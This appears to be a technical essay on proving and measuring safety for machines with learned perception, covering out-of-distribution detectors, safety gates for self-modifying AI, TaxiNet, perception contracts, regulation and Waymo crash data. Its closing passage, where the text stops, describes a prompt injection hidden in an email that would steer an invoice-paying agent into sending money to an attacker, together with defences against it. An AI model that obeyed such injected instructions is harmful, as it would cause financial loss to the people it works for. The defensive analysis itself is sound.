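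A detector of unfamiliar input can give some warning. It typically compares a network's activations on a new image with those on the training images and flags the image when they are far apart, so the machine can slow down or hand over to a person. It may well detect a dirty lens or thick fog. It can also reveal gradual change. If engineers set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary frames, and it flags 6% over a whole day, the surroundings or the camera have almost certainly changed.

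Engineers can measure how often this kind of detector flags familiar input, and conformal prediction can keep that rate below a chosen level. They can't measure its miss rate on unfamiliar input in general, because any test set contains only the kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody thought to collect. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. Surprisingly, the models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than pictures of animals and vehicles, so a detector that flags improbable images would miss the house numbers.

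An ordinary-looking image can also cause an error, as when Yang and Wang's network classified a pedestrian as a statue with high confidence. Many unfamiliar images are harmless, so a car that stopped for all of them would often block traffic. A detector of unfamiliar input is therefore useful as an extra alarm, but it can't restore a bound that distribution shift has made invalid.

### Do verifiers escape these limits?

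*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. For each change, let δ be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and T the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δ values to stay bounded however long the system runs, and the sum of the T values to grow without limit.

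If the gate is a classifier, then

T ≤ C·δ^β

where β lies between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much safe and unsafe changes differ in the features that the classifier sees. Forcing δ towards zero therefore forces T towards zero. In the paper's main example, the gate judges a million changes, and the values of δ may add up to at most 1. The best possible classifier would then accept about 87 changes even if all million were safe. A verifier that accepts half of all safe changes would accept 500,000.

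Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller that is known to be safe in a listed set of scenarios. It uses two numbers: m, the smallest distance between the machine's path and any obstacle, and L, the most the path can move per unit of change in the parameters. It accepts a change only if the change is smaller than m/L. If m is 0.5 metres and L is 10 metres per unit, it accepts changes smaller than 0.05 units. These move the path by less than half a metre, so the machine can't hit anything in the listed scenarios.

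Scrivens states that the classifier result assumes that changes are continuous, that the mix of safe and unsafe changes stays stable, and that the two kinds overlap in the classifier's features. The main theorem also requires δ to shrink at least as fast as a power law, but the limit for a finite number of changes does not.

The number of changes a classifier can accept depends heavily on how much the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap. The figure of 87 assumes that their average scores are one standard deviation apart. At 5.4 standard deviations, the separation in the earlier example of 10 million chat requests, the same formula allows a classifier to accept about 741,000, more than the verifier. Scrivens measured separations of less than 0.1 standard deviations in three control systems, so the classifiers there had a very hard task. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification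 Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens reports that 18 classifier designs failed to meet both conditions on one such system.

However, the comparison is unfair. The verifier's test, whether a change is smaller than m/L, is itself a yes-or-no rule. A classifier given the size of the change as a feature could apply the same rule and accept no unsafe changes. The verifier does better because it has m, L and a safe starting point, while the classifiers have only a few features in which safe and unsafe changes look alike.

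Counting accepted changes also makes the verifier look more useful than it is. All of them are close to the starting point, so the system can't improve much. For four transformer designs, the calculated safe region was large enough for 2 to 12 training steps. Before training can go further, someone has to establish that a new starting point is safe.

The paper's test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, also relied on statistics. Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied the estimate by five as a safety margin. All 50 changes tested inside the region were safe, meaning only that they did not double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

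The narrower claim that a verifier's guarantee is exact within its domain holds if m and L are correct. But the guarantee is useful only where someone can calculate both numbers, and nobody can do that for a camera that has to recognise people.

Bensalem and colleagues start from cases like the camera, but their emphasis is the opposite. Besides the familiar problems of specification and scale, they argue that failures are too easy to find for a perfect network to be a realistic goal. They aim instead for a provable statistical bound on how often a component fails, which engineers then extend to the whole system. This suits learned predicates much better than Scrivens's verifier does, but bounding the failure rate at p still takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

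## Combining a proved controller with a measured detector

A perception contract can link a detector's miss rate to how often the machine that uses it will hurt someone, which the miss rate alone doesn't show. The contract states a bound on the perception system's error, and engineers can prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the error stays within that bound. For the warehouse arm's scanner, the contract is that the reading never differs from the true distance by more than e. For a camera above the arm, it might be that the detector flags a person in every frame that shows one near the arm.

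### The contract bound

Suppose engineers have proved that the arm never hits anyone as long as the camera keeps its contract. Harm then requires a breach of the contract, so

P(harm) ≤ P(breach).

The proof establishes the inequality, and testing gives the value of its right-hand side. The bound is conservative because it counts every breach as an injury.

Both probabilities refer to a whole period of operation. If the chance of a breach is ε in each frame, then over n frames

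P(harm) ≤ n·ε.

At ten frames a second, a camera takes 36,000 frames an hour. With an error rate ε of 1 in 10,000 frames, the bound for one hour is 3.6. This is the expected number of errors, but it doesn't limit the probability of harm, which can never exceed 1 anyway. To bound the chance of harm at one in a million per hour, ε would have to be about 1 in 36 billion. By the rule of three, showing that takes 108 billion frames without an error, or 342 years of filming, even if every frame counted as independent.

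Most single errors do no harm, because the camera takes another frame a tenth of a second later. Engineers can therefore prove the arm safe under a weaker contract, such as that the camera never misses a person three frames in a row. The proof then has to allow for two lost frames, which add 0.2 seconds to the reaction time. The arm and the person approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so the stop signal has to come at a distance of 2.30 metres instead of 1.78.

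The value of the weaker contract depends on how long errors last. Let q be the chance that a miss in one frame is followed by a miss in the next. Runs of at least three misses then begin at a rate of

ε·(1 − q)·q²

per frame. The table compares two cameras that both miss 1 frame in 10,000 while a person is in view. The first camera's errors are independent. For the second, q is 0.9, so a run of misses lasts ten frames on average.

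| Per hour with a person in view | Independent errors | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Separate runs of misses | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Runs of three or more | 0.000000036 | 0.29 |

The first camera breaks the weaker contract about once every 28 million hours, and the second about once every 3.5 hours. Lasting errors are more realistic, since a person whose dark coat makes the camera miss her in one frame is still wearing it in the next.

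Engineers can't estimate q from a test set of separate photographs, so they need video. They can also count whole approaches instead of frames, so that it doesn't matter how errors cluster within an approach. But at 100 approaches a day, a limit of 1 breach in 1,000 approaches still allows one breach every ten days on average.

### TaxiNet

The contract bound counts all breaches equally, but some errors are much more dangerous than others. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) traces the consequences of each error in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never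 turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with confusion matrices measured on 11,108 labelled images. They divided position into five bands and heading into three. The counts for heading were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left (2,101 images) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
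| Right (1,972 images) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives a probability. TaxiNet reads a straight heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. A second matrix gives the probabilities for position. When the aircraft is on the line, TaxiNet places it correctly with probability 0.842, too far right with probability 0.148 and too far left with probability 0.010.

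These probabilities go into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state is the aircraft's true position and heading. At each step, the chain draws a reading at random from the matrices, the controller picks a steering command for that reading, and simple rules of motion give the next state. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a chain, computes the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

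The first steps are easy to work out by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. Both readings are correct with probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. Some wrong readings cancel out, which raises the probability of going straight to 0.614. The aircraft turns right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121. After a right turn, it is to the right of the line and pointing right. Another right turn would break the 35-degree limit, and the controller orders one with probability 0.037, usually because TaxiNet misreads the aircraft as on the line and pointing left. The chance of breaking the limit with two right turns is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The chance of breaking it with two left turns is about 5 in a million, because TaxiNet rarely misreads a left heading.

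Under a contract that requires every reading to be correct, the bound for the same two steps would be 68%. The chain gives a far lower figure because, from the starting position, breaking the heading limit takes at least two wrong commands and leaving the taxiway takes three. The aircraft still has a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time check. From a separate set of 5,554 images, they extracted rules about TaxiNet's internal values that indicate when a reading is probably off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. Heading accuracy was 76% on the images that passed, compared with 70% on the full set, and position accuracy was 66%, compared with 62%. The check reduces the chance of breaking the heading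 limit in the first two steps from about 1% to 0.4%.

The model assumes that each new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing, whether or not the previous one passed. Ten failures in a row would then happen about once in 30 million attempts. With a dirty lens, such runs would be common, and the aircraft would abort far more often than the model predicts.

The matrix entries are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the chance of failure, but it could only handle runs of up to four steps within a two-hour limit. Without intervals, the model checker analysed 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. The chain also assigns zero probability to any error that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

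### Bright and dark taxiways

All these results assume that the images are representative and that conditions don't change, but accuracy can vary widely with lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. They found that it read the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones, both far from the 70% in the original study.

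They built a separate Markov chain for each condition, analysed 20 steps in each, and joined the results to cover 40 steps. The table gives the highest chance of failure when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and heading straight.

| Light in the first and last 20 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
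| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result for a single pooled matrix. An airport that relied on it would overestimate the danger in bright light tenfold and underestimate it badly in the dark. The pooled model also lets the light change at every step, so it can't represent a long dark stretch in which errors persist. Separate matrices capture these persistent errors, but a wet taxiway that reflects the sun would need its own images.

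Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for longer runs. Suppose that a 20-step stretch fails with probability at most ε from any permitted starting distribution, and that an aircraft that gets through it ends in a permitted distribution. Then k stretches in a row fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In bright light, the rule applies with ε = 1%, and the bound on the risk passes 50% after 69 stretches, or 1,380 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the rule applies with ε = 30.6%, and the bound is 97% after ten stretches. These bounds can be well above the true risk.

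The bound stays at zero only if ε is zero. Watson and colleagues found such a case in a simulated model racing car that steers by laser scanner. From suitable starting positions, none of the perception errors in their data could make the car crash on a straight track, so the result holds for a straight track of any length. On a loop of four right turns, the same car failed with probability up to 6.9%, and on four left turns up to 33.8%. They warn against relying on the exact figures, because the models heavily simplify the real systems, but the comparison still suggests running the car only clockwise until someone improves its left turns.

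### Correcting a reading with a perception contract

A contract can allow different errors in different situations. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe a contract as a function M that gives, for each true state x of the machine, the set M(x) of readings the perception system may produce. Let R be a set of safe states in which a controller with perfect readings can keep the machine. The contract has to meet two conditions:

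- Conformance: in every state in R, and in every environment covered, the actual reading belongs to M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, the controller's response to any reading in M(x) keeps the machine in R.

Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the machine's motion, but they can only test conformance, which concerns a neural network's perception of the world. Earlier researchers used such contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing before deployment.

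Miao and colleagues use these contracts while a car is moving. Their method can't look up M(x) because the car's true state is unknown, so it computes all the states that could have produced a given reading. Suppose the contract allows a 10% error in the distance to the car ahead. A reading of 20 metres could then come from any true distance between 18.2 and 22.2 metres. The method corrects the reading to the riskiest of these distances, 18.2 metres, and passes that to the controller.

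They proved that this keeps the car in R if conformance holds and the states can be ranked by risk, so that an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Braking fits this ranking well, because braking hard enough for a car 18 metres ahead is also hard enough for one 22 metres ahead. Steering fits less well, because if the possible states include both edges of the lane, a correction that keeps the car in the lane at one edge would steer it out at the other.

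Miao and colleagues trained a network to estimate the possible states instead of deriving them from a contract. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, collected over three hours of simulated driving. They tested the correction on cars that followed another vehicle in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect readings, all 54 runs were safe. With learned perception, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe, although the researchers had deliberately chosen harsh conditions for the rest. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect readings.

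In the other 12 runs, the true state was outside the estimated set at some point, so the theorem didn't apply. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At ten readings a second, that would be almost one breach of the contract every second, which makes the contract bound useless here. The 33 recoveries are therefore experimental results that the proof alone doesn't explain, and they suggest that the controllers tolerated many short breaches.

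### Conformal shields

Miao and colleagues had no guarantee of how often their set would contain the true state. Conformal prediction can give that guarantee if new images are exchangeable with the calibration images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with a shield, which normally assumes perfect information about the state. A network outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

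Suppose an aircraft's network can't tell whether the aircraft is on the line and heading straight, or to the right of the line and pointing right. Turning right is acceptable in the first state but not in the second, so the shield permits only going straight or turning left. If the set of possible states contains both "at the right edge, pointing right" and "at the left edge, pointing left", no action is acceptable in both, and the aircraft has to stop or call for a human operator.

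The theorem that Scarbro and colleagues prove applies only to perfect perception. Suppose the shield permits an action only if the chance of failure over the next few steps, assuming the best choices afterwards, is at most λ. If the system never gets stuck, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this bound is already 96% after 30 steps.

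Scarbro and colleagues leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work, even for a single step. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the aircraft goes. If the calibration images come from an unshielded aircraft that wanders over the whole taxiway, they are not exchangeable with the images a shielded aircraft sees. Engineers could collect new images with the shield running and recalibrate, but this changes the shield's behaviour again. Scarbro and colleagues propose repeating the cycle but have not tested whether it converges.

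They did measure the combined system's performance, using a model checker like the one in the TaxiNet study and 5,500 images from a simulated robot on a taxiway. The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used only the network's single best guess, but it sometimes left the robot stuck. When the conformal shield's sets contained the true state 95% of the time, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with the single-guess shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it was less likely to finish.

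### Conservative perception models

The single probabilities in TaxiNet's matrices may be too optimistic. A conservative perception model replaces each one with an interval, and the model checker searches the intervals for the values that make failure most likely. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds such models for a car that should brake for a stationary obstacle.

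They divide distance into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each. A larger sample isn't enough to make the model safe, because the probability also varies within a bin. In one of their tests, an artificial detector detects the obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. Suppose 30 to 40 metres is one bin, and the detector detects the obstacle in 100 of 200 images spread evenly across it. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.43 to 0.57, which includes neither 0.62 nor 0.38. With more images, the interval would be narrower and exclude even more of the true values.

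Cleaveland and colleagues therefore estimate how much the probability changes within each bin and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. Here the change is 24 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 18% to 82%. Bins 2 metres wide need only 5 points of widening but contain fewer images. One with 20 detections in 40 images would have an interval of about 29% to 71%. Very narrow bins would contain so few images that their intervals would be wide again.

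The researchers proved that, at a chosen confidence level, the resulting range contains the true probability that the car is safe. The proof assumes that the widening is at least as large as the real change within each bin. They estimate this change with a simple curve fitted to the data, so the assumption can fail if detection drops suddenly at some distance. They report that the assumption largely held in their experiments.

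In the test with the artificial detector, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The calculated range contained the car's observed safety rate for every bin width tested. Without the widening, the range contained that rate only when the bins were very narrow. The method was also conservative in a driving simulator with YOLO11, a widely used object detector.

Intervals don't solve the problem of lasting errors. Suppose a detector notices an obstacle 99% of the time on clear days and 9% of the time in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. The average is 90%, and with enough data the interval around it might be 89% to 91%. On a foggy day, the true probability is 9% for the whole journey, so the guarantee doesn't hold when the driver most needs it.

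### Validating the model in a new environment

Engineers can at least check whether a model fits the place where they intend to use it. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add this check to an interval model. Their method has three steps, each with its own margin for error:

1. They collect data in the original environment and build intervals that contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α.
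2. A model checker proves that every system within those intervals is safe with probability at least 1 − β.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its true values also lie within the intervals.

The result is a guarantee, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − β. The model checker proves the probability bound, and the new data support the confidence. If the environment has changed too much, the confidence falls, which is a sign that engineers should not rely on the proof.

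Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four new datasets from the original environment, every run succeeded, and the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. They then shifted the position estimates by a constant amount in ten other environments. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

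These shifts were large, at least 2.45 units for a vehicle that only had to get within 2 units of its target. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether the model still applied, so the test doesn't show how well the method recognises moderate changes. The reported confidence is also the median over all the vehicle's possible positions, whereas the theorem covers the worst position. The confidence could be lower than reported at up to half of the positions, and a vehicle can fail at any of them.

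The guarantee is weak compared with what direct testing shows. Each of the four sets contained 1,000 successful runs, enough on their own to establish a success rate above 99.4% with 99% confidence. Part of the gap comes from dividing space into squares, which makes the model include movements the real vehicle would never make. In one comparison, halving the width of the squares raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same vehicle. A low guarantee may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous vehicle. Smaller squares make the model bigger, however. The model of a second test system, a car that has to climb a hill, needed about 23,000 transitions even though the system has only two state variables.

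A model is more useful when engineers change the controller, because direct tests of the old controller don't apply to the new one. The intervals describe only perception, so the model checker can reuse them. For example, an engineer could use TaxiNet's matrices, with no new photographs, to test a controller that turns only after two matching readings. However, the matrices don't show how often the same mistake happens twice in a row.

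The validation takes place before deployment and requires data with known true positions, so it can't notice fog that arrives a month later.

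## Choosing an architecture for a deployment

An engineer who has a proved controller and a measured detector still has to decide whether the two together are safe enough to use. The decision takes five steps:

1. Set the highest tolerable rate of harm.
2. List the predicates in the specification and mark those that need a detector.
3. Find out whether the system has a safe fallback, an action that prevents harm when the detector fails.
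4. Calculate the risk that remains.
5. If the risk is above the limit, restrict the setting, add an independent safeguard or don't deploy.

### Calculating the remaining risk

Suppose a camera looks for people near the warehouse arm. The fallback is a pressure-sensitive skin that stops the arm when it touches someone, before it can injure them. People come near the arm N = 2 times an hour, the camera misses a share m = 1/1,000 of them, and the skin fails in a share f = 1/100 of contacts. If every miss leads to contact, the rate of injuries is

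N·m·f = 2 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 2 in 100,000 per hour.

With a limit of 1 in a million per hour, the risk is 20 times too high.

A rate per hour is hard to judge without multiplying it by the hours of use. If 500 such arms each run for 2,000 hours a year, the limit allows one injury a year, while the calculated rate implies 20. Someone has to decide whether one injury a year is acceptable, and that depends on whether the injury is a bruise or a crushed hand.

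The least reliable number is f, because it must be the skin's failure rate in the cases the camera misses, not in contacts generally. If the camera mostly misses people who crouch, and the skin works poorly on the underside of the arm, the skin might fail in 1 in 10 of those cases. The risk would then be 200 times the limit, even though both components would still match their data sheets.

Testing the two parts separately takes much less data than testing the whole system. By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and 300 contacts without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. Showing directly that there are at most 2 injuries per 100,000 hours would take 150,000 hours without an injury. The separate tests are enough only if the 300 contacts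 resemble the ones that would follow a miss.

| Change to the example | Injuries per hour | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 100,000 | 20 |
| A fence cuts approaches to one every ten hours | 1 in a million | 1 |
| A second detector catches 95% of the people the camera misses | 1 in a million | 1 |
| A second detector catches half of them | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| The skin fails in 1 of 10 contacts after a miss | 2 in 10,000 | 200 |

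With the fence and the better second detector, the arm only just meets the limit, so a small error in any of the estimates would put it over again.

Removing a learned predicate often takes less work than improving its detector. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers too often try to make the AI itself safe when they could add a separate, conventional safety function. Nuclear plants, for example, have trip systems that shut down the reactor regardless of what the main controller does. With such a system, bad decisions by an AI controller cause unnecessary shutdowns instead of accidents, and a company needs much less rigorous evidence about shutdowns than about accidents.

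Their argument works well for industrial plants and fenced machines, but their example of a car is less convincing. They would leave collision avoidance to radar or lidar with simple rules, and keep the car in its lane with a cable under the road that its sensors can follow. The cable would replace a learned predicate with a measured one, but installing it would require digging up the roads.

### What regulators accept as evidence

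A company's own risk calculation is rarely enough for a regulator. The table gives the status of the main standards and rules as of December 2026.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, with its supplement DO-333 | Aircraft software, including the use of proofs | In use since the 2010s |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
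| NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists or works with people in aviation | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | First published in 2020, third edition in 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses of AI, and AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

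Aviation has the longest experience with proofs. DO-178C sorts software into levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The American regulator, the FAA, recognises DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, in its circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation from shortly before DO-333 came out, a proof can replace some tests, but some testing is always necessary. The model used in the proof must also be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real software could do.

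Under DO-178C, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324 to fill this gap. According to their slides on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes any function that needs an assurance level above C. Regulators usually allow a level C failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fleet of aircraft can accumulate. Nobody can test for the level A rate of one failure in a billion hours. The limit is therefore roughly the highest level that statistical testing can support, although the committee's stated reason is caution about a new technology.

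The draft's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, now lists publication for the end of December and a companion report on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for mid-2027.

EASA is writing rules as well as guidance. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal, and that a second will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which no human may be present. An EASA discussion paper (2026) lists what authorities might ask an applicant: where the system may operate, how it performs in abnormal conditions, how the developers chose and labelled their data, and how they will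 notice if its performance declines. EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, which is close to Winther and Fredriksen's position.

For road vehicles, developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its data and support the result with an assurance argument. UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. It lists topics the safety case must address but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no technology, so a company can comply using proofs, tests or both.

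The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, mainly because the supporting standards were late. It also moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered cars and aircraft, where most of those rules don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then need only one conformity assessment for a machine and its AI.

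The new law also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count as having a safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people. If an independent scanner stops a robot arm whatever the AI does, the AI that plans the arm's movements would probably fall outside the definition. Keeping the scanner separate from the AI also makes the engineering easier.

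### The warehouse arm

The warehouse is a closed site, and the arm can stop safely at any moment. Its owner should use a laser scanner that stops the arm for any object, together with the proved stopping distance. This design has no learned predicate, so the risk calculation doesn't need a person detector's miss rate. It needs only the chance that the scanner, the wiring or the brakes fail unnoticed. Machinery standards rate such stop systems by dangerous failures per hour, and performance level d, a common rating for robot cells, requires fewer than one per million hours. That rate meets the example's limit even if every failure leads to an injury.

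The arm loses working time whenever a pallet or trolley enters the zone. If 12 enter each hour and each one stops the arm for 20 seconds, the arm loses 4 minutes an hour, or about 7% of its time. The owner can recover some of this time by using cameras to propose a smaller zone, as Bajrami and colleagues did.

The choice would reverse if the job required people to work within reach of the moving arm. For example, the arm can't hand parts to a worker if a scanner stops it whenever anyone comes near. The camera system that Thumm and colleagues built in 2026 is then a candidate. Their bound of 9.5 dangerous failures in ten million hours is just below the limit, but it assumes that the person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to the time, the bound for a worker who spends 5 minutes there is about 20 failures in ten million hours, twice the limit.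 The bound also assumes exactly one person, so the owner would need a gate that admits only one.

### A driverless car

A car in city traffic needs detectors for pedestrians, cyclists, lanes and signals, and no action is always safe for it. Even pulling over takes several seconds and depends on the same detectors. Engineers can prove a following-distance rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and the code that enforces it, but they can't list every kind of encounter and calculate the total risk. The workable choice is to use learned perception, check planned movements with proved code, and restrict where the car can drive. The main evidence of safety is then the crash record, and the crash rate people accept from human drivers is a natural upper limit.

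Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the largest record. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows how many crashes with a reported injury occurred per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
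| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the benchmark does, so the percentages depend heavily on how the company estimates human crashes. It starts from police records of crashes on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury figures, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the overall benchmark falls to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%. Waymo announced in September that its cars had prevented injuries to at least 841 people, and without the correction that number falls to roughly 510. The advantage is still large, but Waymo calls the data "unequivocal", which describes the direction of the effect better than its size.

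Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected for human drivers, a reduction of 55. This implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. A count of 3 could occur by chance with a long-run average of up to 8.8, so the reduction is probably at least 85%. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for death rates, but they assumed no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries.

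The reductions also differ by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, against 169. The front-to-rear crashes include some in which another driver ran into the Waymo, which a proof about the Waymo's own following distance can't prevent.

Peer-reviewed studies agree that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Waymo's researchers. The first, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second, over 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the second study also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational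 Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims, which partly avoids the problem of unreported crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, that study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, provides a more independent check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco it had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo itself reports 90% fewer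 injury crashes there. These two figures don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods and use different benchmarks.

None of this evidence transfers to other companies' cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Waymo's record also doesn't fully transfer to its next cities. The company is preparing to launch in Denver, where it snows far more than in any of the five areas in the table.

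A new developer faces a harder problem because it starts with no driving record. The human benchmark for serious injuries is 0.21 crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three the developer needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about eight months to cover that distance. Simulation, track tests and trips with a safety driver can reduce the risk before launch, but the first passengers and pedestrians still face a risk that nobody has measured.

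This architecture limits the service area and makes the vehicle drive cautiously, leaving long gaps that other drivers fill. Deployment would stop being justified if the confidence interval for the serious-injury rate no longer lay below the human rate, or if the operator planned to drive in snow or on freeways based on data from dry city streets.

### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

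A company might use an AI agent to read incoming email and pay suppliers. An attacker could put a prompt injection in an email to get the agent to send them money. The company can train a detector to recognise such instructions, or use a design such as CaMeL, which prevents text in an email from determining the agent's actions.

Suppose the agent reads a million emails a year, 100 of which contain such an instruction. A detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate lets 5 attacks through and holds back about 10,000 harmless emails, or about 40 every working day. The agent might ignore some of those 5 attacks, so the annual loss could look tolerable.

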